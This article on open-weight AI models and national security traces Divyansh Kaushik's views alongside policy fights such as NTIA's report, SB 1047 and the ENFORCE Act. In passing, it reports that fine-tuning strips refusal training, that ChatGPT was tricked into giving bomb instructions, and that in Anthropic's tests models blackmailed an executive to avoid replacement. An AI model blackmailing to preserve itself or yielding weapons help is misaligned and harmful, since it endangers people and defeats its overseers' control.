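# Divyansh Kaushik on open-weight AI models and national security

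## Who Divyansh Kaushik is and what releasing model weights means

Divyansh Kaushik is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University who advises on artificial intelligence and national security in Washington. He has spoken about releasing model weights, which means putting a finished AI model on the internet for anyone to download. Most of the leading Chinese developers do this, and so do some American ones. Releasing weights matters for national security partly because countries that build on another country's models may come to depend on that country, and partly because a downloaded model can do harm that nobody can then stop. According to other people's accounts of his interviews, Kaushik wants the United States to spread its own models abroad and to be wary of Chinese ones. He has written little on either point himself, so his position has to be partly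 inferred.

### From Carnegie Mellon to Beacon Global Strategies

Kaushik's doctoral research was on models that remain reliable in unfamiliar environments, according to *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, a profile by his employer, Beacon Global Strategies. This is an old problem in machine learning. A program that learns to tell good film reviews from bad ones may rely on words that happened to accompany praise in its training examples, and then fail on restaurant reviews. Kaushik received his degrees in 2019 and 2022, according to Carnegie Mellon University's alumni profile, *Divyansh Kaushik*. In 2022 he became a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, and in 2023 its associate director for emerging technologies and national security. He worked there on AI research funding, technical standards, research security and visas for foreign scientists. The university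 also credits him with work on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, for which he studied supply-chain security.

In June 2024 Beacon Global Strategies (2024) announced that Kaushik had joined its technology practice as a vice president. Beacon is an advisory firm that says it devises strategies to help companies meet their business objectives. He advises technology companies and startups on national security questions about AI and semiconductors, according to *Divyansh Kaushik*, a page by the Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation, the Indian charity that paid for part of his studies. Such companies can gain or lose from the rules he talks about. Neither Beacon nor the foundation names his clients or connects his views with a client's interests. Beacon's website still listed him in September 2026, but without a current title.

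### What the weights are, and what changes when they are public

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns the text of a request into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A program selects one of these, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone who has them needs only a fairly short program and enough computing power to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

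The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access through an app or an online interface. Customers send text in and get text back. After selling access, the developer can still watch for misuse, close an account, filter requests before they reach the model, fix a fault for every customer at once, or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model gives most of that up. Other organisations can host the model on their own machines, which might suit the developer as well as its users. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, after which others could supply the capacity. At one byte per number, though, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so running it requires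 a data centre rather than a laptop. Smaller open models run on a single chip, with weaker results.

Users of an open-weight model also don't have to send their data to its maker. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, counts this among the benefits, along with a wider range of people doing AI research and less market power for a few large developers. The agency also lists possible harms to national security, safety, privacy and civil rights through deliberate misuse, failures of oversight or a lack of clear accountability.

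Releasing a model's weights makes misuse easier because users can change them. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can train the model a little further, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Any filters the developer ran on its own computers aren't included with the weights. An analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* calls removing the safeguards "relatively easy" and expects the risk to become significant once open models can hack into companies on their own.

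A model's weights are a file, and once thousands of people have it, the developer cannot find or disable every copy. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Developers and governments can therefore keep a model from spreading only until its release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that US regulators cannot directly control even the release when the developer is Chinese.

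In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories argue that openness improves security because outside researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The signatories are companies with a stake in the outcome, but their argument about inspection still has force because a researcher who holds the weights can run any test, as often as necessary, without asking permission. Their comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can read source code and see what it will do, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Access to the weights therefore lets outsiders test a model at length but does not show them how it works.

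### Open weights, open source and distillation

People in the policy debate often call any downloadable model "open source". Strictly, an open-source model must also come with enough code, and enough information about its training data, for someone else to study and rebuild it. The difference matters for security because a user who has only the weights cannot check what the model learned from. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative. None included the information about training data that the definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that disclosing the data is possible by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code together.

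Many arrangements fall between the Swiss release and a fully closed model, so Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a gradient. TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025), a summary of an interview with Kaushik, also uses the term "open-source" loosely throughout. The summary doesn't make clear whether Kaushik chose the word, or whether he meant more by it than downloadable weights.

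Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are secret. In a process called distillation, they ask the model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers, which requires only ordinary paid access. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models, has accused the Chinese firms Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale. If the developer then releases the distilled model's weights, anyone can copy abilities that came from a closed American model.

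### How far open models trail closed ones

The benefits and risks of an open model depend on how capable it is. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its September 2026 figures come largely from outside evaluators, and several of them weaken its case.

Two estimates put open models about four months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap on this scale has been eight points, which Epoch equates with roughly four months, though on 1 September the best open model was five points below the best closed one. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which evaluates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model's "time horizon" as the length at which it succeeds half the time.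 Closed models' horizons double about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

In the same fit, open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, so it seems unwise to rely on it for that projection.

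Mozilla takes its price comparison from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points less than the leader at 60% of the price, and two points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Both percentages compare the vendors' list prices per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The leading closed model therefore cost about half as much as Fable 5, so the discount depends a lot on which closed model the buyer would otherwise have used.

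List prices also don't fully reflect what users pay. A model that needs more tokens for the same job loses part of its price advantage, and an organisation that runs the weights itself pays for hardware and staff instead. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price. Low prices don't guarantee use, either. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

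Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, and developers ranked its website code first in a blind vote. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which under the standard formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from tests the vendors ran themselves.

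Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gives a larger estimate of the gap. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, he says his company believes it is six to nine months ahead of Chinese models. He was comparing American with Chinese developers, which is a slightly different question, and he speaks for a company that sells closed models. Four months is the better-supported figure for September. The gap resets with every release cycle, according to Mozilla, so it may have changed since then.

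### What Kaushik is known to have said, and in what form

Kaushik has made four public statements relevant to this subject. Two discuss open models directly, and both were spoken. The other two cover AI regulation and American research more generally.

| Date | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Essay in the online magazine Vox | Full text |
| 2024 | Testimony to Congress | Full text |
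| 3 June 2025 | Interview on TBPN, a technology talk show | Summary by TBPN Digest; no known transcript |
| 1 July 2026 (an aggregator's date) | Episode of the podcast NatSec Matters | Third-party summary; no known transcript |

Because TBPN Digest is a summary rather than a transcript, it is fair evidence of Kaushik's general position but weak evidence of his wording, caveats or emphasis. It attributes some judgements to him by name, such as that a planned Malaysian data centre with 3,000 Huawei chips was inconsequential. Other claims, such as the number of chip dies that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, are unattributed and could have come from Kaushik, the hosts or whoever wrote the summary.

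The podcast episode probably came out on Wednesday 1 July 2026, but the date is unconfirmed. The NatSec Matters episode list had no entry for Kaushik on 21 June 2026, so the episode came out later, and most of the programme's dated episodes appeared on Wednesdays. The programme also has close ties to his employer, Beacon. Michael Allen, one of the three hosts, is a managing director there, and prospective sponsors write to a Beacon address.

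The Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation says that Kaushik often comments for the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg, among others. No press quotation or article of his about open-weight models has been found so far, though a thorough search of newspaper archives might turn one up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Divyansh Kaushik* page lists twelve publications from August 2022 to October 2023. Several are about visas, and none of the titles mentions open models. One entry from May 2023 concerns the release of GPT-4, a powerful model whose weights OpenAI has not made public.

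## Early positions on AI regulation and American research, 2023 to 2024

In a July 2023 Vox essay, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Matt Korda argued that exaggerated stories about AI could lead governments to regulate it badly. Korda studies nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, where Kaushik then worked, and much of the essay is about why AI is not like a nuclear weapon. In September 2024, Kaushik testified to a Senate committee about the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers. Together, the essay and testimony give his views on AI risk and on how open American research should be, though he didn't set out to discuss open-weight models in either.

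### The case against hype

Kaushik and Korda begin with a story, reported by several news outlets including Vox, about an Air Force simulation in which an autonomous drone identified its human operator as an obstacle to the mission and tried to kill the operator. No such simulation took place, and the official who had told the story later said it was only a thought exercise. The story had spread anyway, and Kaushik and Korda point out that it contained everything prominent people had been warning about.

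Kaushik and Korda then argue that such stories do harm because they draw attention away from policy on "both immediate risks and potential catastrophic threats". The essay accepts that AI can be dangerous. As an example of a real risk, it describes how one of them tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make explosives and how to adapt them into a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. They call it hype to vaguely liken AI to nuclear weapons, or misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) to pandemics. They probably had in mind a one-sentence statement of May 2023, which CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* quotes, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons. Kaushik and Korda allow that these people may turn out to be right in the medium to long term, but argue that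 a steady supply of alarming headlines is a poor way to manage the risk.

In the last step of their argument, the authors conclude that AI and nuclear weapons need very different rules. They argue that nuclear weapons have no use except destruction and can be used only by states, while AI is a wide field that includes social media algorithms and medical diagnostics, and private citizens can use it fairly easily. They divide nuclear policy into attempts to eliminate the weapons and attempts to regulate them step by step, but up to that point they propose no specific rules for AI. They ask for "nuanced regulations" and warn against simple ones that might strangle the technology. This part of the essay doesn't mention licences for AI developers or the release of model weights, so it doesn't show Kaushik's views on either.

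### Where the essay is vulnerable

Others made similar arguments. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published a month before the essay, says that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, but finds no hard scientific evidence that AI poses an existential risk. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes people too confident that governments can stop models from spreading.

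Kaushik and Korda are right that nuclear treaties make a poor template for AI, but the difference they rely on, that AI is hard to contain, is a reason to worry more about released weights. Anything private citizens can easily use is also available to people who mean harm, and no small group of governments can keep it from them. A side-by-side comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists decentralisation, light regulation and frequent open availability among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons, and none of these makes AI safer.

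Whether or not the analogy holds, the two technologies are also causally linked. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in Arms Control Today, notes that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. The authors' own dirty-bomb experiment also suggests this.

Their opening example, an Air Force simulation that never took place, has also become dated. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers ran somewhat similar simulations. They gave sixteen models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email, along with the news that an executive planned to replace the model, and many of the models resorted to blackmail. The researchers had built the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results show that models can act this way under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The 2023 reporting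 was still false. But the "medium to long term" is short in this field, where the length of tasks closed models can handle multiplies by about four and a half each year, at the rate Mozilla derives from METR's data.

### The Commerce Department's test

The US government took up open weights directly in 2024. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for a report on them, and the department's agency NTIA gathered 332 public comments before publishing it on 30 July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is built around marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what already exists. For a risk to count, it has to meet all of these conditions:

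- It is greater with open weights than it would be if the same model were closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation, since nobody can recall those.

Kaushik and Korda's experiment shows how demanding this is. ChatGPT gave out bomb-making instructions, but it is a closed model, so that result alone is not evidence against open weights. Such evidence would have to show that an open model helps more than both a tricked closed model and an ordinary web search. Openness does make some difference, because only a closed model's developer can block a newly discovered trick for every user.

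The evidence in mid-2024 suggested that the added danger was small. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and noted that a weapon-maker would still need materials, expertise and laboratory equipment. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites exercises in which teams planning a biological attack did about as well without a language model as with one. NTIA thought the effect on hacking was unclear and that phishing might be the largest near-term problem.

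The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crosses them. Closed models would serve as an early warning, since open ones tend to match them "within months or years". By September 2026 the gap was around four months, which left a government very little time to test a closed model, interpret the results and pass a rule.

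More fundamentally, NTIA admits that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone has released the model. The third condition could also miss risk that builds up over a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. NTIA warns that the existence of one unsafe model is no excuse for releasing another, but a regulator who compared each release only with its predecessor could still approve them all.

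### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was recommending patience, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. A California Assembly committee described the bill's aim as preventing catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any yet known. It would have required developers to set up safety programmes before they began training. The legislature passed the bill on 29 August 2024, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

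The bill would have been harder for developers of open models to comply with, though it did not single them out. Companies that publish weights can't supervise what others do with them after download, so any duty to prevent later harm burdens these companies most. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* objects to such a duty, arguing that regulators should hold developers responsible only for known harms native to the model and otherwise regulate the systems that deploy it. Reason reported that students and faculty at the University of California, together with researchers from more than twenty other institutions, warned that developers would release fewer open models and that their own research would suffer.

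Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he valued open models and had tried to accommodate them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he pointed to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and to amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". These amendments largely answer the complaint about downloaded copies, but they also remove much of the bill's protection in cases where nobody can withdraw the model.

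Much of the disagreement is about whether large models could cause a catastrophe at all. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argues that if they could not, the bill was overkill, because startups, academics and anyone who wants to run a model on their own machine depend on open weights. CSIS asks whether restricting open weights would be like restricting nuclear exports or like the Cold War bans on public-key cryptography. Governments later repealed those bans, and public-key cryptography now protects online banking.

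CSIS also makes a defence case for open models. When the US Army chose its new long-range assault aircraft, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not offer full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS argues that AI software poses the same problem, since only the vendor can adjust a closed model's weights. If the model is open, rival contractors can compete for that work. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to want some open models to exist, though CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and had no cost figures for AI.

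Kaushik made no known statement on SB 1047. He testified to the Senate two weeks after the bill passed and six weeks after the Commerce report, and he mentioned neither.

### Testimony to the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, Kaushik described the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories as a national asset that China was trying to copy and steal from. He appeared before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 12 September 2024 as a senior fellow of American Policy Ventures, and his biography there omits Beacon, which had announced his hiring in June. The committee's official transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), includes his spoken answers.

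Kaushik told the senators that China had increased its research budget by 10% a year for seven years, a rate that would nearly double it. But the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, had already said that the US government does not trust China's spending figures, so he was using counts of published research to compare the two countries.

Kaushik's argument about espionage relied heavily on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which tells citizens and organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". He wrote that Chinese researchers "may be legally obligated" to share information with their government, but when speaking he said the law required them to share all of it, which goes further than the quoted text. He also counted at least 60 publications in 2024 that people affiliated with the laboratories had produced with scientists from the "Seven Sons", seven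 Chinese universities with close military ties. He wanted to end such collaboration for anyone with taxpayer funding. Helena Fu, the Energy Department's witness, had already told the committee that the department had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with those universities, though individual scientists can write papers together without such cooperation.

Kaushik's written recommendations are broad and include no specific funding request. He wanted to make the laboratories more secure, use them more fully and attract foreign talent. He supported the last recommendation with figures showing that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States but only 20% took their first degree there. He opposed blanket bans on Chinese students, citing a former counterintelligence chief's remark that 99.9% of the roughly 350,000 in the United States were there legitimately. Taken literally, that would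 leave about 350 who were not, but the percentage sounds like a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

Kaushik was more specific when senators questioned him. He wanted agencies to show scientists evidence from real cases of theft, because vague warnings don't persuade them. He also wanted better protection for laboratories' joint research with companies, and a clearer line between open and secure research. He said basic research could stay open "if it was truly basic research", but that hypersonics, which the National Science Foundation had funded as basic research, did not qualify. He thought officials should decide in advance what to make public. Kaushik did not extend this rule to model weights, and his views on government-funded weapons research are weak evidence of his position on commercial AI models.

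Kaushik's written statement and spoken answers do not mention model weights or how to protect them. Open models came up at the hearing when Fu said that the department's nuclear security agency was testing them alongside proprietary ones. Kaushik came closest to discussing them in an answer about how to tell which country leads in AI. He said that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead", but that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was producing "amazing models" and that "they actually publish all their results", which he described as very competitive. DeepSeek was by then publishing weights too, but he mentioned only results and did not say whether publication was good or bad for the United States. He added, without giving a source, that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek to work on AI.

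Kaushik also said little about shared computing. The other witnesses described the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power, including an Energy Department supercomputer. Kaushik said he agreed with everything they had said and moved on to the difference between the two agencies involved. He did not discuss the programme in his written testimony.

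Kaushik's testimony on AI risk is consistent with the essay. He called government tests of whether AI systems could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons "critical to our national security", and he and Korda had treated this kind of danger as real. He did not mention misaligned AI. According to summaries of his later interviews, he discussed "takeoff", a rapid acceleration in AI progress, and sleeper agents. These topics sound closer to the warnings he had criticised in 2023, but it is hard to tell from summaries alone whether he had changed his mind or was answering his hosts' questions.

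## The 2025 proposal to spread American open models abroad

Nine months after his Senate testimony, Kaushik made his first known proposal about open models. According to TBPN Digest, he argued on 3 June 2025 that the United States should get American open models into geopolitical swing states before Chinese ones became established there. He wanted two government lenders, the US Development Finance Corporation (DFC) and the Export-Import Bank, to finance the effort. His reasons were distrust of Chinese models and the price of closed ones. He argued that nobody in Kenya would pay $200 a month for the best closed models.

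The summary describes swing states as countries now under China's influence that American technology could draw away. Kenya fits that description only loosely. Chinese loans paid for most of its railway from Nairobi to Mombasa, but the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. The summary gives no budget for the proposal and doesn't name any American model to send.

Kaushik's TBPN interview lasted about fifteen minutes, according to the timings on the episode page, and also covered chips and the Gulf states. The page includes an automatic transcript that readers can use to check his wording, though it contains errors, such as "Code two" for the investment firm Coatue. TBPN Digest used the word "flood" for the strategy, but Kaushik may not have.

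### What the two lenders could pay for

The DFC lends to private projects in developing countries, guarantees other lenders' loans, insures against political risk and buys shares. It could, for example, own part of a data centre in Nairobi. FDD's *Supercharging the Development Finance Corporation* (2024) describes the agency's purpose as supporting US foreign policy through such deals in emerging markets. Its total commitments were capped at $60 billion when Kaushik spoke, and the cap has since risen to $205 billion. The investor Lonsdale calls this a "budget" in *Ben Black Runs America's $200B Foreign Investment Fund*, but the agency expects to get most of the money back.

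The Export-Import Bank has the narrower job of helping foreign customers buy American goods and services through loans, guarantees and insurance, so it needs a sale to finance. Downloading free weights isn't a sale, but the bank could finance the servers that run the model, a contract with an American cloud company, or the engineers who adapt the model to Swahili. How much it can lend usually depends on how much of the product is American, which complicates financing for chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. In 2019 Congress told the bank to compete with Chinese lenders in several fields, including AI, and the bank has loosened its American-content rules for those fields.

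Either lender would therefore be paying mainly for computing. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because a data centre full of American chips can run a Chinese model as easily as an American one, and the operator can switch in an afternoon. A loan would spread American models only if it came with a condition about software.

Kaushik pointed to Microsoft's April 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, as a model for attaching conditions. The deal came with an agreement between the American and Emirati governments, and G42 had to phase out Chinese hardware within a set period and restrict military and intelligence access. According to the summary, the United States has no rule against Chinese AI software "being deployed abroad with US backing", which suggests that Kaushik would have welcomed one. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the hardware condition, because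 inspectors can count the Huawei servers in a building but need access to a server itself to find out which weights it is running.

### Two hundred dollars a month in Kenya

A $200-a-month subscription costs $2,400 a year, more than Kenya's economic output per person in 2024, which was roughly $2,200. Kaushik was therefore right that hardly anyone there would pay for one. But $200 was the price of the top consumer plans. OpenAI also sold a $20 plan at the time and gave away a limited version, and most Kenyans would have compared an open model with these.

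Renting an open model by the token from a hosting company is cheaper still for ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page relaying figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists output prices of $4.40 per million tokens for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The table assumes one person uses a million output tokens a month.

| Way of paying | Cost per year | Share of Kenya's output per person |
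|---|---|---|
| Top subscription, $200 a month | $2,400 | 109% |
| Standard subscription, $20 a month | $240 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5, by the token | $600 | 27% |
| GLM-5.2, by the token | $53 | 2.4% |

A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or 25,000 a day for a month, which is more than most people would read. But Swahili usually needs more tokens per word, and models that reason before answering use tokens the user never sees. The table leaves out input costs, which are small on the cheapest models. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at $0.10 per million input tokens and a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi at $0.14.

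Most people who pay $200 a month do so because they use far more than this, often for programming. The gap is just as wide for them, since $200 buys about 45 million output tokens from GLM-5.2 and 4 million from Fable 5.

The arithmetic supports Kaushik's view that open models suit poorer countries, but it doesn't show that American lenders need to finance them. A Kenyan developer with an internet connection and a bank card can already rent GLM-5.2, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Any American model that the DFC backed would have to compete with that price. Public finance could pay for what renting by the token doesn't provide, such as a data centre inside Kenya for a ministry that won't send its records abroad. Income per person is also the wrong measure of what a ministry or a bank can afford.

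### Had Chinese models already become established?

Kaushik's proposal depended on moving first, but download figures suggest that it was already late. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of the new modified models on the site that month were based on Chinese models.

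Downloads are a poor measure of use. One downloaded copy might serve a million customers or sit unused on a disk, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Counts of modified models have a different bias, because they include models that developers modify and publish but miss those that companies adapt privately. Stanford HAI points out that no central source can track where people run open models.

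Usage data are a closer measure, but they cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models from many companies, records how many tokens each model handles. The venture capital firm a16z, which studied these records with OpenRouter, puts Chinese open models at up to 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. That must mean all usage on OpenRouter, since the records leave out people using ChatGPT's own app, companies buying directly from a developer, and anyone running weights on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can compare prices easily, so they probably favour cheap models more than most buyers do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that by July 2026 Chinese open models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens.

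These figures describe developers worldwide, many of them in rich countries, and are not broken out for Kenya or any other swing state. Still, they are consistent with one another, and it would be surprising if buyers with less money had made the opposite choice.

An early lead may not last. Llama had one, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it, as Stanford HAI recounts, but within about two years they had passed it. On a marketplace like OpenRouter, developers can sometimes change models by editing one line of a program. Easy switching weakens Kaushik's case for urgency, but it also means that American developers could win users back. Switching is probably slower for a government that has adapted a model to its own language, trained staff on it and built services around it. If lock-in exists, it is most likely in government projects like these, and the DFC would have more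 influence over them than over individual programmers.

China might also weaken its own position. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that Beijing had announced draft export controls that suggested it might move away from open weights. Countries using Chinese models would keep the copies they had but might not get newer models.

### What Washington has done since

Seven weeks after the interview, the White House adopted something close to the financing half of Kaushik's idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models and described them as having geopolitical value, but left developers to decide whether to release their weights. An executive order issued the same day directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order offered selected packages federal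 loans, guarantees and equity investment, the tools of the Export-Import Bank and the DFC. There is no evidence that Kaushik influenced either document.

The order doesn't require the models in a package to be open. A consortium could qualify by selling a foreign government American servers with a closed model. It would have a commercial reason to do so, because a closed model keeps earning fees after the sale, while an open one earns its developer nothing unless the developer also sells hosting or support. Kaushik's proposal depends on someone wanting to deploy the free model, and the order doesn't create that incentive.

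American companies have since released more open models for their own reasons. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, though by December Stanford HAI counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above it on a popular leaderboard. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, which Axios describes as a bet that customisable models will increase demand for its chips. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

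In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 200 companies and organisations asked mostly for domestic support: computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions. They didn't ask for export finance. Putting domestic support first may be more useful, since financing can't spread an American model that buyers don't want.

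Other American policies have worked against the export drive. In Fortune (2026), the analyst Sam Bresnick says that cost is the main reason companies move to foreign models, but that the Trump administration's "helter-skelter approach to AI regulation" makes the problem worse. In his view, it helps China present itself as the responsible country that gives the world cheap models as a public good. A government choosing what to build on for ten years would reasonably worry about a supplier whose rules change without warning. Open weights partly address that worry, because the US government can't take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

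### ChatBIT and the ENFORCE Act

Washington can't take a model back from China's military either. On 1 November 2024, seven months before Kaushik's interview, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned the model on public information about military affairs and tested it with requests such as describing the US Army Research Laboratory. In their paper, according to GZERO Media, they anticipated using it for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Llama's terms of use forbid military applications. Meta told Reuters that the researchers had broken those terms and that it had taken some action against them, but it could not disable their copy.

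Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for export controls to "keep American AI out of China's hands" (Fortune, 2024). He had in mind the ENFORCE Act, a bill already before Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would authorise export controls on AI models that make it substantially easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* says it could effectively stop American developers from releasing weights at all.

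The two descriptions are compatible. Export controls normally depend on the destination, so a company may be free to sell a machine to Japan but need a licence to sell it to China. A file on the public internet is available everywhere, so a developer can't publish a model for users in Kenya if it needs a licence for China. For any model the bill covered, export control would therefore have amounted to a ban on open release. How many models it covered would have depended on the Commerce Department.

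The ACLU (2024) had objected to the bill that May, months before the Reuters story. In a letter, it argued that open models speed up research because they are cheaper, easier to adapt and better for checking other people's results. It also raised the First Amendment. A federal appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, and the bill would have covered whole AI systems, including their code. The ACLU acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether every part of a model counts as speech. Weights seem harder to defend as speech than source code, since nobody can read them.

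Congress didn't pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. When Kaushik spoke in June, American developers could legally release any model weights they chose.

### The reply that the model was old

Meta dismissed ChatBIT as the use of a "single, and outdated" model. Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph* makes the same argument, noting that the researchers had used the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, which was eighteen months old and ranked 155th, last, on a leaderboard of language models. Chinese models ranked as high as sixth on the same list, ahead of Meta's newer Llama 3.1. China's military had better models at home, and presumably preferred them for the same reasons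 the Pentagon prefers American ones.

That part of the reply is stronger now than in 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Chinese military laboratory that chose Ergo would therefore give up about twelve weeks of progress. An overall score can hide areas where the American model is better, but the laboratory would have no general reason to choose it. CNAS (2026) warned in August about the Chinese military's adoption of Chinese models.

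The age of the model behind ChatBIT was always a weak defence, because nothing would have stopped its builders from picking a new one. The Foundation for American Innovation was concerned with future models anyway. It argued that Meta, by lobbying against the ENFORCE Act, was tacitly admitting that it meant to release models with military uses, which China's armed forces would exploit immediately. The weakness of the first Llama doesn't answer that argument, and Hyperdimensional accepts that frontier models may one day be too dangerous to release.

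Keeping models closed has its own limits. Just Security points out that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself to users as Claude, a possible sign of distillation. It also warns that restrictions would leave the market for open models to China. Hyperdimensional similarly predicted in November 2024 that if Washington banned open releases of frontier models, Chinese models would dominate in poorer countries while American companies sold luxury AI to the rich. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even without a ban, though restrictions could have widened that lead.

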